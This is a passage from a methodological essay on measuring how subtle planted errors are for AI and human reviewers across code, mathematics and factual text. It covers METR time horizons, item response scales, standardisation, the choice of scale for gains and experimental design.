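Here p is the chance that the model completes a task, t is the geometric mean time of the people who succeeded at it, and h is the model's time horizon, the value of t at which p is 50%. The slope β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) gives an average β of roughly 0.6 on these tasks, with logarithms to base 2. A model with a one-hour horizon would then complete 77% of 15-minute tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks.

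For planted errors, t could be the mean search time. Suppose an AI reviewer catches 50% of the bugs that take programmers 20 minutes to find, and 80% of the mathematical errors that take mathematicians five minutes to find. With β at 0.6, its horizon is 20 minutes in code and about 25 minutes in mathematics. A reviewer with a 20-minute horizon in both domains would catch 77% of the five-minute errors, so the difference in subtlety accounts for nearly all of the 30-point gap between the two catch rates.

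### Whether equal times mean equal difficulty

This calculation works only if the time humans need predicts how hard an error is for the AI reviewer. Human time predicts difficulty fairly well on METR's tasks, where Kwa and colleagues regressed the models' average success rate on the logarithm of human time and got an R² of about 0.8. The models also tended to succeed at the same tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.73. That supports the first premise, but the tasks differ enormously in length, which makes it easy for models to agree on their order of difficulty. In Zubeldia and colleagues' study of planted errors, the correlations between reviewers were only about 0.2 to 0.54.

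Tasks that take people a similar amount of time can differ a lot in difficulty for a model. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, whose time horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An experimenter who happened to pick tasks from the first third would judge the model far more capable than one who picked from the second.

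The choice of tasks has changed METR's own estimates. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

The link between human completion time and difficulty is especially weak for short tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, using a flexible curve instead of a straight line. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes were barely harder for the AI systems than tasks that take 2 minutes. Extending the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

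Many planted errors, such as the typical first defect in di Biase and colleagues' experiment, probably fall in this flat stretch. If error-finding follows the same pattern, an error that takes experts 25 minutes to find may be barely harder for a model than one that takes them three minutes. But Nguyen and Fithian studied software tasks, not reviews, so for planted errors the flat stretch could lie elsewhere or not exist.

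### How the relation changes between domains

In METR's July 2025 comparison across existing benchmarks, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more in software, contest mathematics and science questions. This is encouraging for a scale that covers code and mathematics. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter in visual computer use, where a model works through a screen. With β at 0.6, a model that completes half of the software tasks of a given length would complete about 3% of equally long tasks in a domain where its horizon is 50 times shorter.

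Part of that gap may come from poor tools. Inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75% of failures on one computer-use benchmark, according to its developers. A model that has to click through an online archive could therefore miss a wrong date that it would catch with a text search. The comparison didn't include fact-checking, so it can't show how well human minutes would work as a measure for errors like the Curie date.

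In some domains, length had no useful relation to success. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions about videos under two minutes and 67.4% of those about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. On freelance programming jobs, price didn't predict whether the model o1 succeeded, though it might seem a good proxy for the hours a job takes. In a January 2026 note on the method's limitations, METR repeated that horizons differ between domains by orders of magnitude and that the measure doesn't suit every set of tasks.

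Evidence from ordinary office work supports the same conclusion. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers rate AI output on more than 6,000 kinds of text-based task. From a starting point of 60%, the success rate was only about 6.6 percentage points lower for tasks ten times as long. With METR's average slope, it would have dropped to 17%. The workers reported the durations themselves, and errors in those reports would make the relation between task length and success look weaker than it is. Still, the slope also differed sharply between types of job, and in about half of them it was indistinguishable from zero.

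METR's newest update adds tasks that computers can't easily score. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the models remained weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding. The models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, a task that is closer to reviewing than most of METR's tasks are.

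If errors that take people equally long to find are not equally hard for a model, its detection rates should be interpreted relative to human performance. Suppose a model catches 80% of bugs and 40% of factual errors that each take experts ten minutes to find. Relative to those experts, the model is better at finding bugs than factual errors. The factual errors may be subtler for the model, even though they aren't for the experts.

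### The objection that minutes mix different kinds of difficulty

*The “Length” of “Horizons”*, a critical essay on METR's measure, questions whether time can serve as a general unit of difficulty. A task can be hard because it takes a lot of computation, requires a new scientific idea or involves persuading a stubborn person. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail the Northwest Passage, but it would be odd to conclude that Amundsen's achievement was three-fifths as hard as Shannon's.

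One commenter replies that METR's case is empirical, and that human time is useful if it predicts which tasks models complete, even without a theory of why. This is a fair defence where the prediction holds, but the results above suggest that it holds much better in some domains than in others.

Whether the objection applies to planted errors depends on how the experimenter uses the scale. If subtlety is defined as the time certain experts take to find an error, two errors that take them equally long are equally subtle. The objection applies when the experimenter assumes that other reviewers will also find the two errors equally hard.

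Two errors can have the same mean search time even though one is hidden among many short checks and the other takes a long chain of reasoning to find. METR's definition of a task distinguishes them. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could do them in parallel, and it treats a search for needles in a haystack the same way. In the earlier example of a biography with 60 claims, one historian needs about 20 minutes on average to reach the wrong date, but sixty historians with one claim each would need 40 seconds. By METR's rule, finding the date is a very short task, while finding a flaw that emerges only after 20 minutes of connected reasoning is a 20-minute task.

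### Look-up, execution and deduction

A more basic objection to the second premise is that different kinds of errors require different resources to find. Finding a factual error usually requires looking something up, finding many bugs requires running the code, and finding an error in a proof requires deduction. A new tool may provide one of these resources without the others.

Suppose that programmers take 20 minutes on average to find a bug in a long program if they can only read it, and two minutes if they can run tests. By comparison, only three in ten historians can spot the wrong Curie date in the biography of 15 claims without an encyclopaedia. The table shows the share of reviewers who find each error (the search times are illustrative).

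| Time and tools | Bug in the long program | Curie date |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes, no tools | 22% | 30% |
| 60 minutes, no tools | 95% | 30% |
| 5 minutes, tests only | 92% | 30% |
| 5 minutes, encyclopaedia only | 22% | 47% |

No single ranking of the bug and the wrong date by subtlety is right for all four conditions. The bug is subtler in the first and last rows, and the date is subtler in the other two. Extra time helps the programmers, who can keep reading, but not the historians who don't know the date.

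Even without new tools, reviewers in different domains have different shortcuts. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) tested twelve models in eight domains to see how they treat answers from outside sources. For example, 4 × 28 + 15 is 127, and a reviewer who looks only at the last digits can tell that the answer must end in 7. That reviewer would catch the wrong answer 138 but not 137, although the two are almost equally far from the correct answer, while a reviewer with a calculator would catch both.

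Kawada and Kellis call a check a certificate if every correct answer passes it and running it takes less work than finding the answer. For each domain, they list the certificate that takes the least work and the errors it can't catch.

| Domain | Cheap check | Wrong answers that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Last digit | Those that differ from the answer by a multiple of 10 |
| Systems of linear equations | Substitute the solution | None, if the system has only one solution |
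| Physics | Sign of the result | Any wrong value with the right sign |
| Logical constraints | Test every constraint | None |

The certificate can change even within one domain. The last-digit check works for sums and products but not for exact division, because the last digits of the two numbers don't always determine the last digit of the result.

The paper argues explicitly against a single scalar when it discusses trust in a source. The same model may accept one wrong answer from a calculator and reject another, so one number for its trust in the calculator can't describe its behavior. For the ability to check answers, Kawada and Kellis define a separate score for each model and domain, the average of the share of valid answers the model accepts and the share of invalid answers it rejects. These separate scores could still reflect a single underlying ability. But if each domain has its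 own quick check that misses certain errors, a reviewer who gets better at one check won't necessarily get better at the others.

Whether a model notices an error also depends on its task. When the models had to solve a logical problem themselves, they adopted 93–100% of the wrong answers that they had correctly rejected when asked only to judge them. A scale based on reviews may therefore be of little use for predicting which errors the same models will notice when they use a text for another purpose.

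### Why separate groups of reviewers can't link domains

Even if reviewers agreed on the order of errors within each domain, the experimenter would still need to line the domains up. Suppose that programmers review only code and mathematicians review only mathematics. A common model of detection gives each reviewer an ability θ and each error a subtlety δ, and assumes that

log(p/(1 − p)) = θ − δ

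where p is the chance that the reviewer catches the error. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of detection.

Adding the same constant c to every mathematician's ability θ and every mathematical error's subtlety δ doesn't change the predicted detection rates in mathematics, because (θ + c) − (δ + c) = θ − δ. The predictions for code don't change either, because no mathematician reviews code and no programmer reviews mathematics. Every value of c therefore fits the detection rates equally well, so we can't tell from them whether the mathematical errors are subtler than the bugs.

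For example, if programmers catch 50% of the bugs and mathematicians catch 80% of the mathematical errors, θ − δ is 0 in code and about 1.39 in mathematics. The difference could arise because the mathematical errors are less subtle and the two groups are equally able, or because the mathematicians are more able and the errors are equally subtle. Testing more reviewers and more errors would make the estimate of 1.39 more precise but wouldn't show which explanation is right.

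In Nguyen and Fithian's model, an experimenter can also shift or stretch the whole difficulty scale without changing the predictions. The AI systems in their data attempt tasks from one common set, so a shift moves every task by the same amount. If each domain has its own group of reviewers, its scale can shift independently of the others.

### Reviewers who work in both domains

Reviewers who check both code and mathematics can remove this freedom, but only with an extra assumption. Consider these invented results:

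| Reviewers | Bugs caught | Mathematical errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers | 60% | – |
| Mathematicians | – | 75% |
| People who work in both domains | 50% | 80% |

If the people in the last row, who work in both domains, are equally able in each, the programmers are better reviewers than the mathematicians. In code, the programmers' odds of catching an error are 1.5 times those of the people who work in both domains (60:40 against 50:50). In mathematics, the mathematicians' odds are only 0.75 times that group's (75:25 against 80:20). For equally subtle errors, the programmers' odds would therefore be twice the mathematicians'. Without the last row, the mathematicians might seem to be the better reviewers, because they catch 75% of the errors in mathematics and the programmers catch 60% of those in code.

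If the people in the last row are better at mathematics than at code by a factor of two in the odds, the programmers and mathematicians come out equal. If the difference is larger, the mathematicians come out ahead. We can't tell from the detection rates which is true, because adding c to every mathematical ability, including theirs, and to the subtlety of every mathematical error again leaves the rates unchanged. Recruiting more such people doesn't help if most of them trained as mathematicians and learned to program later.

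Shared items need a similar assumption. The experimenter could turn the lost root into a program:

```python
def roots(a, b):     # solves x*(x - a) = b*(x - a)
    return {b}       # should be: {a, b}
```

Translating the original error into this bug may have changed its subtlety, because the program has no cancelling step to inspect and a programmer can run it. Any difference between the programmers' and mathematicians' detection rates may therefore be due partly to that change rather than entirely to the reviewers.

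AI models are convenient shared reviewers because they can review errors in every domain. *BRIDGE* (2026) proposes a difficulty scale based on models' results and calibrated to human completion times, so that researchers don't have to time people on every new benchmark. Such a scale could cover many more errors than human panels can, but it would still assume that the reviewer is equally skilled in every domain. A model may be much better at code than at history, which would make bugs seem less subtle than wrong dates.

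### Whose minutes count

Search time gives code, mathematics and facts a common unit without shared reviewers. The experimenter can't add a constant to the logarithm of every search time in mathematics, because this would multiply the times and they would no longer match the measurements. But the times still depend on who does the searching. In one of Kwa and colleagues' experiments, contractors took 5 to 18 times longer to fix issues in METR's own code than the people who maintained it. If contractors are timed on code and specialists on Marie Curie are timed on biographies, the bugs will look much subtler than they would with matched experts.

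METR's comparison of domains used times from very different sources. For one set of mathematics problems, a researcher attempted a sample. For contest mathematics, METR estimated how a strong contestant should divide the time in a three-hour exam. For one set of software tasks, it used estimates for engineers who already knew the code. METR tried to keep the assumed skill levels roughly consistent, but there is no obvious way to check that a contestant and an engineer are equally skilled.

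How the times are combined also matters. METR estimates in its January note that using the arithmetic mean instead of the geometric mean would raise average times by about 25%. METR also leaves out failed attempts, partly because people often failed for irrelevant reasons. ErnestScribbler's November 2026 reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that including failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%.

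Leaving out failed searches could have a larger effect on planted errors, because experts often miss them. In the earlier example with ten experts, the geometric mean of the six successful searches is about 10 minutes, while the estimate that includes all ten experts' time is 32 minutes. If experts in another domain find every error, leaving out failures will make only the first domain's errors look easier to find than they are.

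METR's main result, the doubling time of horizons, is more robust than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, whereas the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A constant factor scales the horizons of old and new models equally, so it doesn't affect the growth rate. But it doesn't cancel when comparing domains with different panels. If times are 2.3 times too long in code and 2.3 times too short in history, the ratio between them is wrong by a factor of more than five.

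### Keeping the scale independent of the results

Human minutes can easily meet the fourth premise if a separate panel sets them before the test. A scale based on AI results can't meet it if the same AI systems are then compared, because those systems would have helped decide which errors count as subtle. This circularity also affects panel shares.

A scale can also lose its independence when an experimenter chooses where to apply it. METR leaves a benchmark out of its main comparison if β is below 0.25 for more than half of the models, because human time then predicts success too poorly. This rule is sensible for estimating horizons, but it removes the domains where human time predicts success worst, so we can't conclude from the remaining domains that human time works as a scale everywhere.

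The choice of tasks raises a similar concern. METR says it mostly builds tasks that current models can't do but may manage within a year or two, and that this could introduce selection bias despite its efforts to be fair. An experimenter introduces the same bias by making bugs subtler until a model misses them while leaving factual errors unadjusted. Two errors with equal human times may then differ in difficulty for the model because of how the experimenter chose them.

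### A scale for stated reviewers and tools

One reply to these objections is to give up on a universal scale and build a scale for a stated group of reviewers with stated tools. For example, an experimenter could recruit physics students who can program, give them all a code interpreter, a computer algebra system and an encyclopaedia, and time how long they take to find each error. If a bug and a wrong date each take six minutes to find on average, the two errors are equally subtle for these students with these tools.

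This doesn't require the students to be equally good at programming and history. If they are better programmers than historians, that is part of what the scale measures. The experimenter needs to assume equal ability only when applying the scale to somebody else.

Researchers can use such a conditional scale to compare how subtle different sets of errors are for the students, and to predict what similar students will catch under the same conditions. They can also use it to see where another reviewer differs from the students. If an AI system catches 80% of the six-minute bugs and 50% of the six-minute date errors, it does better relative to the students on the bugs than on the date errors.

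The scale can't show that the AI system is better at code in any absolute sense. Historians might find the same dates in one minute and the same bugs in 30 minutes, and a scale based on their times could reverse the result. The scale also doesn't measure whether programmers are better reviewers than historians, because it isn't based on either group. If the students can no longer use their encyclopaedia, the experimenter has to time them again.

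Specialists can also set a conditional scale, with programmers providing the times for bugs and historians the times for wrong dates. But a "ten-minute" rating then comes from a different group in each field, so the experimenter has to match the groups by some outside standard, such as years of experience. As with panel shares, the results compare an AI system with each profession but don't compare the professions with each other.

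An experimenter can test whether a conditional scale applies to a new reviewer before using it to predict that reviewer's results. Nguyen and Fithian list five conditions to check for any scale with an outside unit. The first three are that the tasks represent the real ones, that one number for ability and one for difficulty are enough, and that the unit means the same for every task. The last two are that the unit predicts success and that equal differences on the scale have equal meaning. They assume that the first three hold for METR's tasks and test only the last two. The third condition is probably the hardest to meet for planted errors in several domains.

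The table compares the five measures with the four premises. All the answers assume that the experimenter measures subtlety before the test and excludes from the test any people or verifiers used to measure it.

| Measure | Same order for competent reviewers | Order survives new tools or time limits | Links the domains | Independent of the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean search time | Partly, but errors with equal times can differ widely for models | No, tools help with some errors more than others | Shared unit, but the experts must be comparable | Yes |
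| Panel share | Partly, since reviewers differ in what they miss | No, each share holds for one time limit and set of tools | Only with shared reviewers who are equally able in each domain | Yes, but circular for reviewers like the panel |
| Size of the edit | No, larger edits can be harder to catch | The size stays the same, but what reviewers catch changes | No, one character can matter more in one domain than in another | Yes |
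| Reasoning steps | Partly, if reviewers know the same facts and lemmas | No, a tool can replace several steps | No, a look-up and a deduction aren't equal steps | Yes |
| Verifier cost | Only for similar verifiers | No, a new tool can reorder the errors | Shared verifier and unit, but its ability may differ by domain | Yes |

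## Comparing detection rates without a shared scale

Since none of the five measures meets all four premises, an experimenter can't simply convert detection rates in code and mathematics to a common scale. We can still compare two reviewers' detection rates directly if they check the same errors under the same conditions, however subtle the errors are. Comparisons between domains need further assumptions, which depend on the claim being made.

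### Reweighting to the same mix

Population statisticians use direct standardisation to compare groups with different compositions. Curtin and Klein, in *Direct Standardization (Age-Adjusted Death Rates)*, illustrate it with two invented communities of 10,000 people. Community A has 50 deaths per 1,000 people and community B has 40, yet A has the lower death rate in every age group. A's overall rate is higher because 60% of its residents are 65 or over, compared with 10% in B. Applying each community's age-group death rates to the same mix of ages gives 42 deaths per 1,000 in A and 52 in B.

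For planted errors, bands of subtlety take the place of age groups. The experimenter chooses a standard mix and calculates

standardised detection rate = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

where p₁ is the detection rate in the first band and w₁ is that band's share of the standard mix. In the opening example, with totals of 50% and 80%, reviewers in both domains catch 40% of the subtle errors and 90% of the plain ones. A mix with half of each gives 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 90% = 65% in both domains. Another mix would change the 65%, but the two domains would still be equal.

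The standardised rates are less precise than they look because the mathematics set has only 20 subtle errors, which now count for half of the result. If one reviewer checks each error, the 95% interval for the difference between the two rates is about ±14 percentage points.

The choice of standard mix can change which domain has the higher standardised rate when reviewers catch more of the subtle errors in one domain and more of the plain ones in the other. Suppose that they catch 50% of the subtle errors and 80% of the plain ones in code, but 40% and 90% in mathematics. Code has the higher standardised rate if more than half of the errors in the standard mix are subtle, and mathematics does if less than half are. Curtin and Klein advise against standardising in such cases.

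Anderson and Rosenberg (1998) point out in *Age Standardization of Death Rates* that no standard population is the correct one. They recommend publishing the rates for each group when a single figure could hide important differences. Between 1979 and 1995, for example, the US cancer death rate fell by 33% among people under 25 and rose by 15% among those 65 and over, while the age-adjusted rate barely changed.

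Zubeldia and colleagues reweighted the citation errors in machine learning papers to match the mix in astrophysics. The gap in detection rates between the fields was largest for errors that a reader could reject from general knowledge of the field. Machine learning had more of these errors, so reweighting the astrophysics errors to match the machine learning mix would probably have left a larger gap.

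### If "subtle" means something different in each domain

Standardisation assumes that a subtle bug and a subtle mathematical error are equally hard for comparable reviewers to find. Suppose instead that the mathematicians labelled 40 errors as plain that would count as subtle under the programmers' criterion. Reviewers caught 34 of those 40. The table shows the mathematics results under each set of labels.

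| Labels | Subtle errors caught | Plain errors caught | Total caught | Rate for an even mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematicians' criterion | 8 of 20 (40%) | 72 of 80 (90%) | 80 of 100 | 65% |
| Programmers' criterion | 42 of 60 (70%) | 38 of 40 (95%) | 80 of 100 | 82.5% |

The standardised rate in code is still 65%, so the mathematics reviewers now seem 17.5 points better, although they caught the same errors as before. The detection rates alone can't show which labels are right.

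Relabelling also raised the detection rate in both bands, because reviewers caught 85% of the 40 errors that moved, which is above the subtle band's average and below the plain band's. Statisticians call this the Will Rogers phenomenon. *What Does Standard 5.8 Measure?*, an article on lung cancer surgery, describes how it can mislead doctors. When surgeons examine lymph nodes more thoroughly, they find hidden cancer there in some patients who would otherwise have been grouped with those whose nodes are clear. Moving these patients to the group with cancer in the nodes improves the average survival of both groups, even if no patient lives longer.

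Wide bands can mislead even if the labels mean the same thing in both domains, because the errors labelled subtle may be mostly borderline cases in one domain and extremely hard in the other. *Impact of tumour size on axillary involvement and distant dissemination* compares an earlier and a later group of breast cancer patients. When the researchers adjusted only for whether a tumour was above or below 3 cm, the relative risk of metastasis was 1.29. When they adjusted for exact size, it fell to 1.09, and the remaining difference from 1 could be due to chance. Narrower bands would also help with planted errors, but each band needs enough errors in both domains.

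### When one set is subtler on every measure

An experimenter can sometimes compare detection rates without bands or weights. Suppose errors in code are harder than errors in mathematics on every measure: experts take longer to find them, a smaller share of a panel finds them, they take more reasoning steps to refute, and they require more work from a reference verifier. If reviewers still catch a larger share of the errors in code, they did better on code relative to the errors' difficulty, however the measures are weighted. This kind of ranking is called dominance.

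Dominance doesn't require converting minutes into reasoning steps or dollars. However, each measure must still rank errors from both domains correctly, so the timed experts and the panels must be comparable across domains. The measures must also cover every important source of difficulty. The experimenter should leave out edit size, because larger edits can be harder to catch.

This method gives no answer in the opening example. The code errors are subtler and reviewers catch fewer of them, which we would expect from equally good reviewers, but worse reviewers could produce the same pattern.

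The measures will often differ on which of two errors is subtler. Ilienko and Jin (2026), in *Pareto points in growing dimensions*, study random points with unrelated coordinates. With d coordinates, the chance that a given point is at least as high as another on all of them is 1/2ᵈ. The chance that d unrelated measures all rank two errors in the same order is therefore twice that, because either error could be the subtler one.

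Measures of subtlety are probably related, which makes agreement more likely. *Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau* (2010) gives formulas for normally distributed measures. If every pair of the d measures has a correlation of 0.5, the chance that they all agree is 2/(d + 1).

| Number of measures | Pairs ranked if measures are unrelated | Pairs ranked if correlations are 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
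| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 25% | 50% |
| 4 | 12.5% | 40% |
| 5 | 6.25% | 33% |

Even with the correlations, four measures leave 60% of pairs unranked. A ranked pair is useful only if reviewers catch the subtler error more often than the other one, which should be fairly uncommon if the measures work.

A large pool of errors makes it easier to find suitable pairs. If four measures of subtlety are unrelated, a random bug has a one in 16 chance of being at least as subtle as a random mathematical error on all four. An experimenter with 100 bugs would therefore have an average of about six possible matches for each mathematical error. The subtlest mathematical errors may have no match, and dropping them limits the conclusion to less subtle errors.

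### Whether help matters more in code or in mathematics

Suppose an AI assistant raises the detection rate from 50% to 70% in code and from 90% to 96% in mathematics. It isn't clear in which domain the assistant helps more. The next table gives the gain on five scales.

| Scale | Gain in code | Gain in mathematics | Larger gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 20 | 6 | Code |
| Log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)) | 0.85 | 0.98 | Mathematics |
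| Share of missed errors now caught | 40% | 60% | Mathematics |
| d′, if false alarms don't change | 0.52 | 0.47 | Code |
| Search speed in the exponential model | 74% faster | 40% faster | Code |

Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, give a similar example of a 100 km car trip. Speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, while speeding up from 60 to 70 km/h, also a gain of 10 km/h, saves only about 14.

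In statistics, two factors interact when their effects aren't additive, as when help produces a larger gain in one domain than in the other. Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of interaction*, call an interaction removable if some change of scale makes the effects additive. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, showed why this matters in memory experiments. The share of words people recall may rise unevenly with the amount they remember, so equal drops in recall needn't mean equal forgetting. We can still conclude that people forget and, likewise, that the assistant helps in both domains.

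One gain in detection rate is larger than another on every scale that keeps the rates in the same order if and only if its range contains the other's. If help raised detection in code from 50% to 97%, that range would contain the rise from 90% to 96% in mathematics, so code would gain more on any such scale. The ranges from 50% to 70% and from 90% to 96% don't overlap, so either gain can be larger, depending on the scale.

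*Buy three but get only two* offers another quick check: in a comparison with two factors, the smallest of the three effects is always uninterpretable. In the original example, the domains differ by 33 points on average, help adds an average of 13, and the interaction, half the difference between the two gains, is 7. The interaction is the smallest, so we can't tell from these numbers where help matters more.

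Both rules assume that the same change of scale applies to code and mathematics. If each domain may have its own scale, only a reversal holds under every change of scale, such as an AI system that finds more bugs than programmers do but fewer mathematical errors than mathematicians do.

When there is no reversal, the choice of scale should depend on the decision. In *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, Rohrer and Arslan simulate a company that tests a mentoring programme during a pandemic. Mentoring cuts the share of employees who quit from 46.0% to 32.1% among on-site workers and from 4.5% to 1.1% among remote workers. The company would prevent more resignations by mentoring on-site workers. But in log-odds, which they treat as a measure of dissatisfaction, mentoring has a larger effect on remote workers. If on-site workers are unhappy only because of the pandemic, it may be better to mentor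 remote workers after it ends. Rohrer and Arslan recommend reporting results on several scales when more than one is defensible.

An organisation that wants to catch as many errors as possible should multiply the percentage-point gain in each domain by the number of errors in that domain. With 100 errors in each domain, the assistant catches 20 more bugs and 6 more mathematical errors. With 1,000 mathematical errors and 100 bugs, it catches 60 more mathematical errors and 20 more bugs. If some errors do more harm than others, the organisation should also weight them by severity.

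The assistant's effect on harder mathematical errors is less straightforward to predict. Suppose reviewers catch 50% of these errors without help. If the gain in log-odds stays the same, they would catch 73% with help, slightly above the 70% for code. If the gain in d′ stays the same, they would catch only 68%. The experimenter would have to test the assistant on harder errors to find out which prediction is better.

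### Putting all the errors in one document

Giving the same reviewers all three kinds of error removes some of the differences between domains. An experimenter could write short reports that each contain a program, a mathematical derivation and a historical passage, and plant errors in some of them. The reviewers, total time, tools and instructions would then be the same for all the errors. If reviewers caught 70% of the bugs and 50% of the wrong dates, the gap couldn't be due to having programmers review the code and historians review the history.

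The reviewers may still know more about programming than about history. They also decide how to divide their time, and a programmer might spend 20 of the 30 available minutes on the code. The experimenter can log the time reviewers spend on each passage and randomize the order of the passages. The passages should also be independent, because an error in a formula that the program uses would make the program wrong too.

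Finding one error might distract a reviewer from another. Zubeldia and colleagues checked for this in the papers that had four errors per copy. The detection rate for an error was 47% when the most severe of the other three was subtle, 50% when it was clear and 45% when it was blatant. The difference between 50% and 45% could be due to chance. They couldn't test whether the presence of other errors matters, because that would have required 12 flawed copies of each paper instead of three.

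A document with three passages needs only eight versions to cover every combination of flawed and sound passages. The bug appears in four of them: once alone, twice with one other error, and once with both. Each reviewer should see only one version of a document. Because reviewers may object more readily in one domain than in another, the sound passages are also useful for calculating a false-alarm rate and d′ for each domain. On Zubeldia and colleagues' clean copies, half of all false complaints were about mathematics.

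### What to report

Readers can check these comparisons, or make their own, if experimenters report the following:

- The reviewers' training, experience and recent practice. Gan and Gan cite an observational study of colonoscopy in which the detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after clinics introduced AI assistance.
- The time limit, whether reviewers could stop early, and whether they knew that the items might contain errors.
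- The tools that reviewers had and the ones they actually used.
- The false-alarm rate in each domain, measured on sound items. In one of Gan and Gan's calculations, accepting false alarms on 20% of sound items instead of 5% raises detection from 21.5% to 50.6% with no change in skill.
- The rule for localisation, and the detection rate both with and without it.
- The calibration panel's size and membership, the criterion for each subtlety band, and the detection rate in each band.
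- The full detection curve, which gives the share of errors found after each amount of time, because the easier of two errors under a short limit can be the harder one under a long limit.
- A sensitivity analysis that varies the standard mix, the boundaries between bands and the scale for gains, and states which changes would reverse the conclusion.
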